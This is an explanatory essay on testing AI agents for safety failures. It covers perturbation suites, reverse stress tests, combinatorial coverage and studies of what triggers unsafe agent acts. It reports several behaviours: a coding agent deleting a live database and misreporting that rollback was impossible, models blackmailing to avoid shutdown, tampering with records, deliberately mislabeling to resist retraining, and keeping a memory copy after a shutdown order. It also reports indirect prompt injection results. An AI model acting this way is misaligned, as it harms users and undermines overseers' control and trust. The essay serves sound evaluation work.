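# Searching for the conditions that break an AI agent's safety

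## What does it mean to search for conditions that break an agent's safety?

Safety testing of an AI agent means running the agent under chosen conditions and checking whether it does anything its operators have ruled out beforehand. Evaluators can write a list of scenarios, run the agent on each and report how it did. They can also start with an outcome they want to avoid, such as an unauthorised payment, and look for the circumstances that cause it. Bank supervisors call this kind of working backwards a reverse stress test. Failure search automates it with a program that picks a condition, runs the agent, and uses the result to pick the next condition.

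### The agent and its surroundings

An agent here is a language model or other learned system that acts through tools over many steps. Definitions vary, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, uses four working criteria rather than a single definition. The system must do most of a task with little oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into parts, cope with loosely specified instructions, and change its environment through tools, which in practice means write access to a computer. Write access matters most for safety because it lets an agent run malicious code directly, whereas a chatbot usually does harm when a person acts on its output, for example by running malicious code it wrote.

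Testing the model alone is therefore not enough. The software around the model feeds it information and carries out its tool calls, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and this software together. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 products they examined.

Everything else the agent meets in use is outside that software: the instructions it has received, the tools and how they behave, the data they return, the memory of earlier exchanges, the people it deals with, and its permissions. A tester can vary all of these, and a *condition* is one full setting of them.

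A well-known accident shows how much the condition can matter. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a development platform. After nine days the agent deleted the production database, which held live records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, by SaaStr's count. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then wrongly reported that nobody could roll the database back. Lemkin recovered the data by hand, according to Fortune (2025).

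SaaStr's account of what went wrong mostly describes the agent's surroundings. Replit used one database for both development and live data, and the agent had direct access to it. Database queries had returned empty results before the agent ran the destructive commands. The agent could not read Replit's documentation on backups, and the platform had no mode for planning without acting. With separate databases, the same commands would have destroyed little beyond test data. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that separation, along with better rollback and a planning-only mode. These measures change the agent's surroundings, not the model.

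It is less clear which part of the condition triggered the deletion. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had "panicked" at the empty queries, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. Identifying the trigger would require rerunning the scenario with one thing changed at a time. No attacker seems to have been involved, which fits a warning in NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* that models may take harmful actions even without adversarial inputs. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, later reported that another coding agent had deleted a company's database in nine seconds.

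### Why a safety failure is not a failed task

If the agent had never finished Lemkin's app, it would have failed its task. Masad said the deletion "should never be possible", which is a different sort of requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), which reviews methods for testing systems such as aircraft and self-driving cars, defines the distinction formally. A *safety property* states that a certain bad event will not occur, while a *liveness property* states that a certain good event will eventually occur. One recorded run containing the bad event refutes a safety property, so it is worth searching for such a run. No finite run refutes a liveness property, because the good event might still happen later.

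An agent can fail at its task without failing at safety, and vice versa. An agent that does nothing fails every task but never makes a wrongful payment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a Washington Post columnist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. The agent found eggs, but it committed a safety failure by buying them for $31.43 without first getting the required confirmation.

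A success rate hides these differences because it counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted file as one failure each. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason. An agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent would still get a good average score.

Someone has to decide what counts as a safety failure before the test, because otherwise the verdict depends on who reads the transcript. Anthropic describes a run in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem. The run failed the test as written, though the customer got a better result than the test's designers had planned for. An airline might well class the same run as a breach of policy.

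### Four questions about the same agent

Some notation helps distinguish similar-sounding questions. It follows *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper on agents trained by reinforcement learning, except that "condition" here has a slightly broader meaning than the paper's "starting state".

Write x for the condition, which the tester chooses. Write z for chance: everything that differs between two runs under the same x and that the tester neither sees nor controls. In a language-model agent z includes the random sampling of words. Turning sampling down to zero does not remove it, because small numerical differences on busy servers can still change the output. The failure indicator c(x, z) equals 1 if the run contains a safety failure and 0 if it does not. The failure probability under a condition is then

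f(x) = P(c(x, z) = 1),

with the probability taken over z. A single clean run shows only that c was 0 once. If f(x) is 0.25, three runs in a row will all be clean about 42 per cent of the time.

One more quantity is needed, the *deployment distribution* p(x), which gives how often each condition occurs in real use. An evaluator might now want to know any of four things:

1. **How does the agent do on a list of conditions?** The answer is f(x₁), f(x₂) and so on down the list, or their average.
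2. **Where does it do worst?** The answer is the x with the largest f(x).
3. **Which failure is most likely?** The answer is the x with the largest p(x) × f(x), the chance that a given use both falls under x and goes wrong.
4. **How often will it fail in use?** The answer is the sum of p(x) × f(x) over all conditions.

Corso and colleagues define the last two slightly differently. They include chance in x, so that every x either fails or does not, and the most likely failure is the failing x with the largest p(x). They also define *falsification*, which means finding any failing x and is easier than searching for the worst case. A tester who knew f would use the same method for both, because Uesato and colleagues show that the quickest way to find a first failure is to run the agent repeatedly on the condition where f is largest.

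The answers can differ widely, as a made-up example shows. Suppose condition A occurs once in a million uses and the agent fails there 90 per cent of the time. Condition B occurs in one use out of ten, and the agent fails there once per thousand uses. Another 10,000 unusual conditions each occur once in 100,000 uses, and the agent fails in each 1 per cent of the time. Everywhere else the agent is safe. The worst condition is A, which accounts for 0.9 failures per million uses. The most likely failure is under B, which accounts for 100 per million. Most failures come from the unusual conditions, which account for 0.1 per million each and 1,000 per million together. Testing only a list of conditions drawn from ordinary business could miss all of these conditions and correctly find a failure rate of zero for those on the list.

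### What each kind of test can answer

*τ-bench* (2024) is a good example of a fixed suite. It tests customer-service agents in retail and other settings, giving them a database of orders, a set of tools and a written policy. A second model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see. Each task is designed so that the policy permits only one outcome, and the benchmark scores the final state of the database and the agent's messages to the customer. Such a suite shows how an agent performs on a set list of tasks, and it allows fair comparison because every agent gets the same ones. Rabanser and colleagues ran 14 models, released between early 2024 and late 2025, on 26 of the benchmark's airline tasks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation throughout.

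A fixed suite can also estimate how often an agent will fail in use, but only if it is a large enough sample from the deployment distribution. According to Uesato and colleagues, it takes at least 1/ε runs to be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below ε. For a car that may crash at most once in 100 million miles, that means at least 100 million miles of test driving. A fixed suite finds the worst condition only if its author included it.

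A reverse stress test looks for that condition. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Stress testing* (2026) defines it as starting from a predefined adverse outcome, such as insolvency, and identifying scenarios that could lead to it. For an agent, the tester fixes the event that makes c equal 1 and looks for an x that produces it. With an estimate of p(x), the tester can also look for the most likely failure. Because the search deliberately seeks failures, the share of its runs that fail reflects how effective the search is and does not directly give the failure rate in use. A search that finds no failures does not prove that the agent is safe, though confidence grows with the range of conditions searched.

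Rabanser and colleagues think testing could have caught the Replit deletion. They suggest grading errors by severity and checking whether an agent still follows an instruction not to delete the database when testers reword it or change the task. That seems plausible, but they are judging in hindsight, and the result would depend heavily on the test environment. Rewording the instruction in a sandbox with separate databases and queries that always return data might have found no problem. A tester who started from the outcome "the live records are gone" would at least have had to ask how the agent could reach them.

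### The refund agent

An invented example will make the later methods easier to compare. A shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the shop's policy document, talks to the customer, and pays through a payment tool. The shop's current policy forbids some refunds, and the agent may pay those only with staff approval. It commits a safety failure if it pays a forbidden refund without that approval. If it turns down a customer who deserved a refund, it has failed at its task, but this doesn't count as a safety failure.

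Five parts of the condition can vary, with four settings each:

| Part of the condition | Ordinary setting | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document | current | outdated; two conflicting versions; missing |
| Payment tool | works | slow; times out; returns an error |
| Customer pressure | none | repeats the request; presses for speed; threatens a complaint |
| Earlier history | none | one short exchange; one long conversation; several conversations |
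| Permission to pay | up to $50 | up to $200; up to $1,000; any amount |

That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. The agent has one weakness, unknown to its owners, that requires three settings together: an outdated policy, a payment tool that times out, and a customer pressing for speed. The outdated policy allows refunds up to 60 days after purchase, but the current limit is 30. Normally this does no damage, because the payment tool checks the date and returns a message that the refund needs approval. When the tool times out, the agent gets no message, so it waits and tries again. It stops waiting and pays through the shop's manual payment form, which has no date check, only if the customer is also pressing for speed.

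History and permissions don't affect whether this happens, so the weakness covers 4 × 4 = 16 of the 1,024 combinations. Anthropic's guide outlines a fixed test for much the same job, with a frustrated customer, an identity check and a cap on the refund. The test is sensible, but this agent could pass it every time. The agent could also pass a suite that starts from the ordinary settings and changes one at a time, because the failure requires three particular settings together and no condition in that suite has more than one of them. Fifty combinations picked at random would miss all 16 about 45 per cent of the time, and even if they included one, the agent might still pass by chance, depending on z.

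Sixteen is about 1.6 per cent of the 1,024 combinations, but that share is not a failure rate. The shop's losses from this weakness depend on how often the three settings coincide in real trading and how often the agent then pays.

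## How should a perturbation suite for an agent be built?

To look systematically for a weakness like the refund agent's, a tester can take tasks the agent already does well, change something in its surroundings, and measure how much worse the agent performs. A *perturbation* is a controlled change to one part of a condition while the rest stays the same. A *perturbation suite* applies a set of these changes to chosen tasks so that the tester can compare the results.

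In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) built one of the most systematic suites so far. In their opening example, which could also happen at the shop, an outdated policy document leads a customer-service agent to approve a refund that current rules forbid. They took 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs across realistic software applications. They made twelve altered versions of every task and ran ten models on all of them.

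### Choosing what to change

Xu and colleagues alter four things that an agent reads: the user's request, the procedures it must follow, the context carried over from earlier exchanges, and the tool contract, meaning the names, descriptions and argument formats that tell the agent how its tools work. Information in each place can be missing, redundant or incorrect, which makes twelve families of perturbation. For the refund agent they might look like this:

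| What changes | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | no order number | a long story about another order | the wrong order number |
| Policy document | no time limit | an old policy beside the current one | 60 days instead of 30 |
| Earlier history | the purchase date has dropped out | an unrelated complaint | a wrong purchase date |
| Payment tool's description | no mention of the amount field | a second, near-identical tool | a wrong account of what the tool checks |

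A grid like this guards against testing only the problems that testers happen to think of, but it still leaves some out. It has no cell for a payment tool that times out, because the tool contract covers what the agent reads about a tool, not how the tool behaves in use. It also has no cell for a customer who presses for speed, because pressure leaves the information intact. The shop could fill in all twelve cells and still include only one of the three settings behind its agent's weakness.

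Other suites vary how tools behave. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) perturbs a single tool call at four points: the tool's interface, the user's intent, the returned output, and the runtime environment, including time-outs and partial results. It tests seven models on simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. Without perturbation, the models succeeded 97.9 per cent of the time. Success averaged 91.8 per cent when the interface changed, 77.3 per cent when the user's intent changed, 68.8 per cent when there were runtime problems, and 45.5 per cent when the returned output was faulty.

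Logs of real use can also help decide what belongs in the suite. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used large logs of people working with agents to select kinds of noise that were both common and damaging, such as contradictory instructions and failed tool calls. A suite built this way loosely reflects the deployment distribution, though a team would do better with its own logs.

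The tester also has to decide how severe to make the perturbations. Published results on tool faults disagree, probably in part because of this choice. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults at random with a probability of 0.2 and found that most models coped almost perfectly. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), a small study of older models, found a pass rate of 98.75 per cent when time-outs were the only fault. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that failed tool calls were the most damaging kind of tool noise. They had a language model write the noise, and tuned its instructions to hurt a strong reference agent, OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. They then froze the instructions and used them on every agent. A random fault has often gone by the agent's next attempt, but noise tuned to do damage may persist.

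Rabanser and colleagues say they model natural variation and incidental faults, and exclude attacks and worst cases. Their near-perfect scores are therefore good evidence that ordinary glitches seldom stop these agents, but not evidence of how an agent would behave in the worst conditions it could meet.

### Pairing each changed run with a clean one

Every altered run needs a control run with the same task, model, software and grader but without the change. Otherwise the tester can't separate the damage done by the change from an existing weakness. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, in scenarios where some transfers were prohibited. The model made or attempted a prohibited transfer in 85 per cent of the ambiguous scenarios and 63 per cent of the baseline ones, so the first figure alone would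 overstate the effect of ambiguity.

Comparing each altered task with its original keeps a few hard tasks from distorting the results. Xu and colleagues run both versions of every task in the same agent software and score them with the benchmark's own grader.

### Checking that the task can still be solved

A change can make a task impossible instead of harder. Suppose the tester deletes the purchase date from every place the refund agent can look and gives it nobody to ask. No agent could then process the claim correctly, so the tester would learn nothing about this agent from its failure.

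Xu and colleagues handle this with a pipeline. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, identifies a part of the task that can bear a change. A language model then writes the edit, working from examples of what it may alter and what it must leave alone. If the edit removes something the agent needs, the authors add a simulated user who will supply it on request. Finally, a separate model that took no part in the writing checks that

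- only the declared part has changed;
- the goal and the correct answer are still the same;
- at least one route to success remains;
- the altered task actually runs.

A candidate that fails any check goes back for regeneration.

One of the APEX tasks shows why an edit should leave the agent a way to recover the missing information. The agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add, which required the buyer's trading multiple, 17.1. The edit removed that number from the notes of an earlier conversation but left it in a slide deck, and the agent could also have asked for it. The agent neither used the deck nor asked, and it reported the purchase price, $2,097.0 million, instead of the correct answer, $5,871.6 million. Because the number was still available, the failure was the agent's.

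One flaw in the pipeline is that DeepSeek-V4-Pro both helped construct the test and was one of the ten models tested. It had the second-smallest relative loss on APEX-Agents. That may be a coincidence, since its loss on Toolathlon was only slightly smaller than average, but testers can easily remove the doubt by excluding any model that helped construct the test.

A model can quickly judge whether a changed task is still solvable, but people should check a sample of its verdicts. Zheng and colleagues did this for their hardest kind of change, in which evidence goes missing from a tool's output. A person judged whether the answer in each of 60 cases could be recovered, at least in part, from what was left. It could be in 20 of 20 light cases, 14 of 20 medium ones and 7 of 20 heavy ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that unrecoverable tasks do not explain the failures. That seems right for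 the light version but not for the heavy one, where 13 of the 20 sampled cases could not be recovered from the output alone and the seven models together solved one case out of 48. The models could also see the user's request, which may have helped a little. Even so, low scores at that level reflect impossible tasks as well as fragile agents.

For safety failures, the tester needs to check instead that the agent still has a permitted course of action. An impossible task can be a fair test of safety, because the agent can still decline, wait or ask for help. With an outdated policy, a payment tool that keeps timing out and an impatient customer, the refund agent may be unable to settle the claim, but it can leave the claim open and call a member of staff.

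### Repeating runs and reporting the difference

One run of each version is rarely enough. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, repeating every set-up ten times. The overall score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical repeats, depending on the set-up. The number of repeats needed depends on the size of the difference the tester wants to detect. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which studied a single coding task, detecting a model upgrade took about 21 runs of each version, and telling apart different agents built on the same model took roughly 39 to 113.

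AgentPerturb runs each version of a task only once, and because there are twelve altered runs for every clean one, the clean score is much less reliable than the altered score. Qwen3.8-Max scored 12.0 on the clean Toolathlon tasks, which is 3 tasks out of 25, and 7.1 on the altered ones, a relative loss of 40.8 per cent. If it had happened to pass one fewer clean task, the loss would have been 11 per cent. If it had passed one more, the loss would have been 56 per cent. Extra repeats would therefore help most on the clean tasks.

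For a suite with n tasks, a simple way to report the result is this. Run each task several times clean and several times perturbed, and let dᵢ be the difference between the two success rates on task i. The estimated effect is the average of the dᵢ, and its standard error is

s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the dᵢ. The sample size is the number of tasks and not the number of runs, because runs of the same task resemble each other. If s is 0.4 and there are 25 tasks, the 95 per cent interval reaches about 16 points either side of the estimate. A measured drop of 15 points would then be compatible with no effect at all. Xu and colleagues give no such intervals for their main losses.

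Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy under perturbation by its clean accuracy and cap the ratio at 1. They do this separately for tool faults, for changes in the environment such as renamed fields or new date formats, and for reworded prompts, with five rewordings of each task. Using a ratio makes strong and weak agents comparable. But when a change has no effect, chance will still push some ratios above 1 and others below. The cap lowers only the ones above 1, so the average comes out slightly too low.

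Faults and format changes barely affected most of the models the team tested, but rewording still separated good models from bad ones. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which continues the work with newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, shows the same pattern. It also corrects the team's measure of consistency between repeated runs. The old formula gave zero to any task whose runs did not all agree. The new one is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that succeeds in four out of five runs now scores 0.36.

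Ratios are unreliable for safety failures because a good agent's failure rate in clean runs may be zero. The difference in percentage points, given with the number of runs, is better. Twenty clean runs without a wrongful payment are compatible with a true rate as high as 14 per cent.

### What AgentPerturb found

All ten models did worse on the altered tasks in both benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents (a relative loss of 21.8 per cent) and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon (26.4 per cent).

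Clean scores poorly predicted which models would lose the most under perturbation, so someone choosing a model for the refund desk could not judge its robustness from a leaderboard. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the clean APEX tasks, but with perturbations Hunyuan-3-High dropped to 54.1 and Qwen3.8-Max to 36.4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best clean score, 88.0, and fell to 47.0, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 84.0 to 80.3. These two models differ by a single point on the general capability index that Xu and colleagues used. More capable models tended to lose less, and the top three lost less than half as much as the others on average, but with ten models the link was not statistically significant.

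The most harmful kind of change varied by benchmark. In the five models with detailed results, altered procedures did the most harm on APEX-Agents, while information missing from the user's request did by far the most on Toolathlon.

A smaller analysis by Xu and colleagues, covering 67 edits to tool contracts, all tested on Hunyuan-3-High, is more suggestive for safety. Removing a tool lowered success by about 5 points, adding a fake one by about 4, and rewriting a tool's description by 21. One edit changed a file-reading tool's description to say that it could read only certain file types. Xu and colleagues suggest that an agent notices when a tool is missing, but a tool with a false description still runs without an error, so the agent gets no signal that it has misunderstood. This explanation is plausible, and it would be a problem for anyone relying on error messages as a safeguard. But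 the groups were small (19 rewritten descriptions) and covered different tasks, so the ranking could change with more data.

The agents also seldom doubted what they read. In 27 of 30 cases where DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the clean task but failed on the altered one, the transcript contains no remark that anything might be wrong. The agent didn't suspect its inputs in any of the 30. The sample includes only failures, so it can't show how often doubt leads to recovery.

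### Combining changes

AgentPerturb makes one change at a time, which lets it attribute a loss to a cause. For the same reason, it cannot find a weakness that appears only when three settings are combined.

Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs of changes, with the changes in each pair drawn from different families. At medium severity, the models succeeded 44.8 per cent of the time with both changes applied and 62.1 per cent with only the worse one. At heavy severity, the rates were 20.0 and 29.2 per cent. They conclude that the difficulty of a combination cannot be inferred from the lower of the two single-change scores.

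Some of that gap is to be expected, because two changes are harder to handle than one even when they are unrelated. In the paper's averages, the milder change alone left success at about 89 per cent at medium severity and 72 per cent at heavy. Multiplying the two single scores, as if the changes acted independently, predicts roughly 55 and 21 per cent for the combinations. The medium combinations did clearly worse than predicted, and the heavy ones did about as predicted. This calculation is rough because it multiplies averages over different models and pairs. The individual pairs varied a lot. Adding competing evidence to a contradictory request did more harm than most combinations, while a few combinations were easier than the harder of their two changes alone, perhaps because a blatant fault is simpler to recognise than a subtle one. It is therefore safest for testers to run any combination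 they care about.

Running every full combination of settings soon becomes impossible. Software testers' standard compromise is a *covering array*, a list of tests that includes every combination of settings for any two parts of the condition, or any three, and so on. Programs such as ACTS and PICT generate these lists, as *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) notes. The method rests on the assumption, stated in *TestifAI* (2026), that most failures come from only a few factors acting together.

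The refund agent has five parts with four settings each. The settings of any two parts can combine in 4 × 4 = 16 ways, so a list that covers every pair of settings needs at least 16 tests. Sixteen are enough, because they can be arranged so that no pair repeats. But the settings of any three parts can combine in 64 ways, and 16 tests can cover only 16 of those. If the tester assigns the settings to the arrangement at random, the chance that one of the tests combines an outdated policy, a time-out and a hurried customer is 16/64, or 25 per cent.

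| Suite | Tests | Chance of including the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary condition plus every single change | 16 | 0% |
| Conditions picked at random | 16 | 22% |
| Every pair of settings | 16 | 25% |
| Conditions picked at random | 64 | 65% |
| Every three settings | 64 | 100% |
| All conditions | 1,024 | 100% |

For this weakness, covering every pair of settings is barely better than picking tests at random. Covering every triple takes 64 tests and is certain to include the combination that triggers the weakness, but only because that combination has three settings. If it had four, the same 64 tests would include it 25 per cent of the time. No array helps if the tester didn't think to list customer pressure as something that varies.

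A suite can also include the weakness and still miss it, because the agent may not fail on every run. Suppose the agent makes the wrongful payment in half of its runs under those settings, and the shop has a budget of 64 runs. Running each test in the triple list once finds the failure 50 per cent of the time, while running each test in the pair list four times finds it 23 per cent of the time. When the aim is to discover an unknown failure, it is better to spread the runs over more tests than to repeat each one. Repeats are useful once the tester has a suspicious condition and wants to know how often the agent fails under it.

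The best evidence on how much single-change tests miss comes from models that answer questions about images, not from agents. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) altered pictures and questions separately in 40 ways and then together in 400. Of the questions that two Qwen models got right under each change alone, 26 to 29 per cent failed under at least one combination. Fewer than 0.6 per cent of the individual combination tests on those questions failed, so an average would have hidden the problem almost entirely. With 25 extra tests per question, arrays covering every pair found 53 to 57 per cent of the vulnerable questions. Starting with the harshest combinations found 65 to 68 per cent, and an order learned from other models' failures found about 80 per cent. If agents behave similarly, a team's records of past failures could be more useful than a pairwise array for choosing which combinations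 to test.

### Scoring safety failures as well

Nearly all the numbers above measure whether the agent completed its task, which could be badly misleading for the refund agent. A suite that scored only whether the customer got the money would count a payment through the manual form as a successful recovery from a time-out.

Wang and colleagues partly fix this by counting a run as a success only if every step was valid. That excludes runs that succeed by luck, but it still combines safety and task success in one score. Giving each run separate scores for the task and for safety is more informative.

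*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for office work, with 201 tasks in email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program extracts every change the agent made, replays them to check whether the task was completed, and separately flags any that are not on the list, so no language model is needed as a judge. Of the runs that achieved their goal, 12.8 per cent also included an unauthorised change. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first, but the figure was still 4.1 per cent without them. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same completion rate, at 87.6 and 88.1 per cent, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9 per cent of its runs, compared with 7.5 per cent for GPT-5.4.

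A list of permitted actions can't cover every rule, such as one requiring the agent to verify a customer's identity properly before discussing an order. For such rules, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and grade each violation as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Their safety score is 1 minus the share of runs with a violation times the average weight. The language model can make mistakes. Also, eight low violations in a hundred runs give the same score as two high ones, 0.98, so a shop would want the counts at each level.

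For the refund agent, the permitted list should follow the shop's current policy, whatever document the agent is given. Otherwise an outdated policy would change the definition of a safety failure along with the agent's behaviour, and the test would pass every time. The log should also keep attempts that a safeguard blocked, because they show what the agent would have done without it, even though they aren't safety failures. For example, when the outdated policy is the only change, the agent tries to pay a 45-day-old claim and the payment tool stops it. Recording that attempt would give testers a lead after one perturbation, without the suite having to hit all three settings at once.

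## Which conditions make agents act unsafely?

The refund agent breaks its payment rule only when three settings occur together. Researchers looking for triggers in other agents have linked unsafe acts to five kinds of condition: a goal that conflicts with a rule, time or resource pressure, a threat to the agent's continued operation, hostile text in tool results, and accumulated memory.

The evidence is better for some of these conditions than for others. Many experiments put an agent in a bad situation and count how often it misbehaves. That shows the failure can happen, but only experiments that change one thing at a time show what caused it.

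### A goal that conflicts with a rule

In 2025 a team led from Anthropic reported that, in a simulated office, models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has since reported much better behaviour on those tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) followed up with new simulations. In one, a founder who is closing his company asks the agent to clean up a file that lists a suspicious payment to himself. Helping him means hiding evidence from investors. In 20 runs per model, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records every time, GPT-5.5 did so 13 times, Claude Opus 4.8 once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never.

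These counts show a failure that recurs in several models. They don't show which part of the story causes it, because the team reports no matching version with, say, the founder's excuse removed. The counts also don't rank the models fairly. The team developed the scenario by testing it on a few particular models, and it warns that a low rate in another model may only mean that nobody found the version that would make that model fail.

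*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader study, with 1,072 scenarios and 12 models. In one scenario the agent handles building permits. According to a summary, every inspection has passed, but the source records list a fire inspection as outstanding, and the user keeps pushing to get the permit through. The agent checks the records and then closes the permit anyway. Across all scenarios, a judge rated 47.1 per cent of runs unsafe. The rate ranged from under 10 per cent for two Claude models to over 80 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. Of the 16 risk types, misleading context had the highest rate, at 77.9 per cent. But each risk type has its own scenarios, so that ranking could reflect the difficulty of the scenarios as much as the type of risk.

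The team held the scenario fixed and varied only whether the agent was told that it was trusted to work independently or warned that out-of-scope actions were prohibited, with half the runs in each condition. Most models acted unsafely less often with the warning than with the statement of trust. Without a neutral version, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the warning and how much from the trust.

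More informative on this point are Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*. They wrote 16 dilemmas in which breaking a rule would serve a user or keep the agent running, and ran ten models 25 times on each. Eight of the ten ended more than 65 per cent of their runs with a forbidden act. The team then started from a baseline condition and changed one factor at a time:

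| Change from the baseline | Runs ending in a forbidden act |
|---|---|
| Goal implied instead of stated | 44.2% |
| Agent told that it bears responsibility | 57.6% |
| Environment firmly rejects violations | 64.1% |
| Prompt adds rule-based ethics | 65.6% |
| None (baseline) | 70.3% |
| Agent told that the user bears responsibility | 76.9% |
| Low stakes instead of high | 88.2% |
| Environment gives only minor warnings | 98.7% |
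| Prompt adds utilitarian ethics | 98.7% |

With so few dilemmas, differences of a few points could easily be chance. The large differences are less likely to be. One of them is that the agents broke more rules when less was at risk, so a test with higher stakes is not necessarily a harsher one. The effect of weak warnings matters to the shop because its payment tool normally rejects a forbidden refund, and a time-out removes that rejection.

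Lynch and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment that changes only one thing, although it uses a single judging task and not a long agent run. A model reads a transcript in which another model refused its operator's instruction on ethical grounds, then labels whether the instruction was followed. The correct answer is always no. The experiment varies a sentence in the prompt about how the label will be used. When a truthful label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 per cent of 90 calls. It did so in 18.9 per cent when the sentence was removed and in 3.3 per cent when the consequence was reversed.

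Nothing else had changed, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. The rule to label accurately conflicted with something the model appeared to value. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in only 11.1 per cent of calls in the first version, but the team had picked transcripts about causes that Claude models tend to defend.

### Pressure and threats

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of pressure, with 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an agent copying or entrenching itself). Each scenario offers the agent a safe tool and a forbidden one that would do the same job. The instructions name the forbidden tool and explain the harm it would do. The safe tool always returns an error. If the agent hasn't used the forbidden tool after up to 12 turns, it receives increasingly strong pressure messages,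 up to 12 in all. The pressure takes one of six forms, including a shrinking deadline, dwindling computing resources and the prospect of the agent's replacement.

Across 12 models, the agents used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6 per cent of scenarios without pressure and 46.9 per cent with it. All six forms of pressure raised the rate.

That looks like a straightforward comparison, but the two conditions differ in more than pressure. The unpressured run has one round of up to 12 turns. The pressured run has thirteen rounds, and a single misuse in any of them counts. An agent with a small, constant chance of misuse per round would do much worse over thirteen rounds even if the messages had no effect. If p is the unpressured rate and every round is an independent chance, the expected rate is 1 − (1 − p)¹³. For four of the models that gives:

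| Model | Without pressure | With pressure | Expected from repetition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |

The figures in the last column are probably too high, because an agent that resists in one round of a scenario is likely to resist in the next. Even so, repetition could explain much of the rise in the first three models, though it can't easily explain the rise in Gemini 2.0 Flash. More than 90 per cent of GPT-4o's misuses came immediately after a pressure message, which is also some evidence that pressure matters. But GPT-4o often stopped working on the task until the next message arrived, and a neutral reminder might have restarted it just as well. Sending twelve neutral messages to a control group would show how much of the rise comes from repetition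 alone.

A second comparison in the same study is much better controlled. Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept its function, the ban and the warnings the same. Average misuse under pressure rose from 46.9 to 64.2 per cent, and for OpenAI's o4-mini it rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent. So a tool's name can also affect whether agents act unsafely. The shop might get different results depending on whether it calls its manual payment form "manual payment" or "approval bypass".

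The evidence that threats to an agent make it act unsafely is weaker than the attention they get would suggest. Wang and colleagues found forbidden acts in 72.8 per cent of runs where the agent's own survival was at stake and in 75.4 per cent of runs where loyalty to a user was. The two sets of runs used different scenarios, and neither included a version without the motive. Lynch and colleagues describe a simulated agent that secretly kept a copy of its memory after its operator told it to shut down, but that is a single transcript. Agents facing replacement do sometimes break rules, but the newer experiments don't show that this motive is any worse than loyalty to a user.

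### Hostile text in tool results

An agent reads emails, order notes and web pages that strangers can write. If one of them contains an instruction, the agent may follow it as though the operator had given it. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*.

*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 long tasks in 28 simulated environments. The user's request is always innocent, and a program checks the final state of the environment to see whether the agent did the user's task, the attacker's, or both. The success rate depended heavily on the style of attack. Against GPT-5, one familiar style succeeded 1.2 per cent of the time, while five others succeeded between 33 and 59 per cent of the time. Testing only the familiar style would have made GPT-5 look nearly immune.

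An attack can succeed with little effect on an agent's score on the users' tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.8 per cent on those tasks without an attack and 81.7 per cent under the style that worked best against it. Under that style, the attacker's task succeeded 63.2 per cent of the time, which anybody watching only the users' tasks would have missed. GPT-4.1's score on the users' tasks, however, fell from 78.6 to 41.3 per cent under one style.

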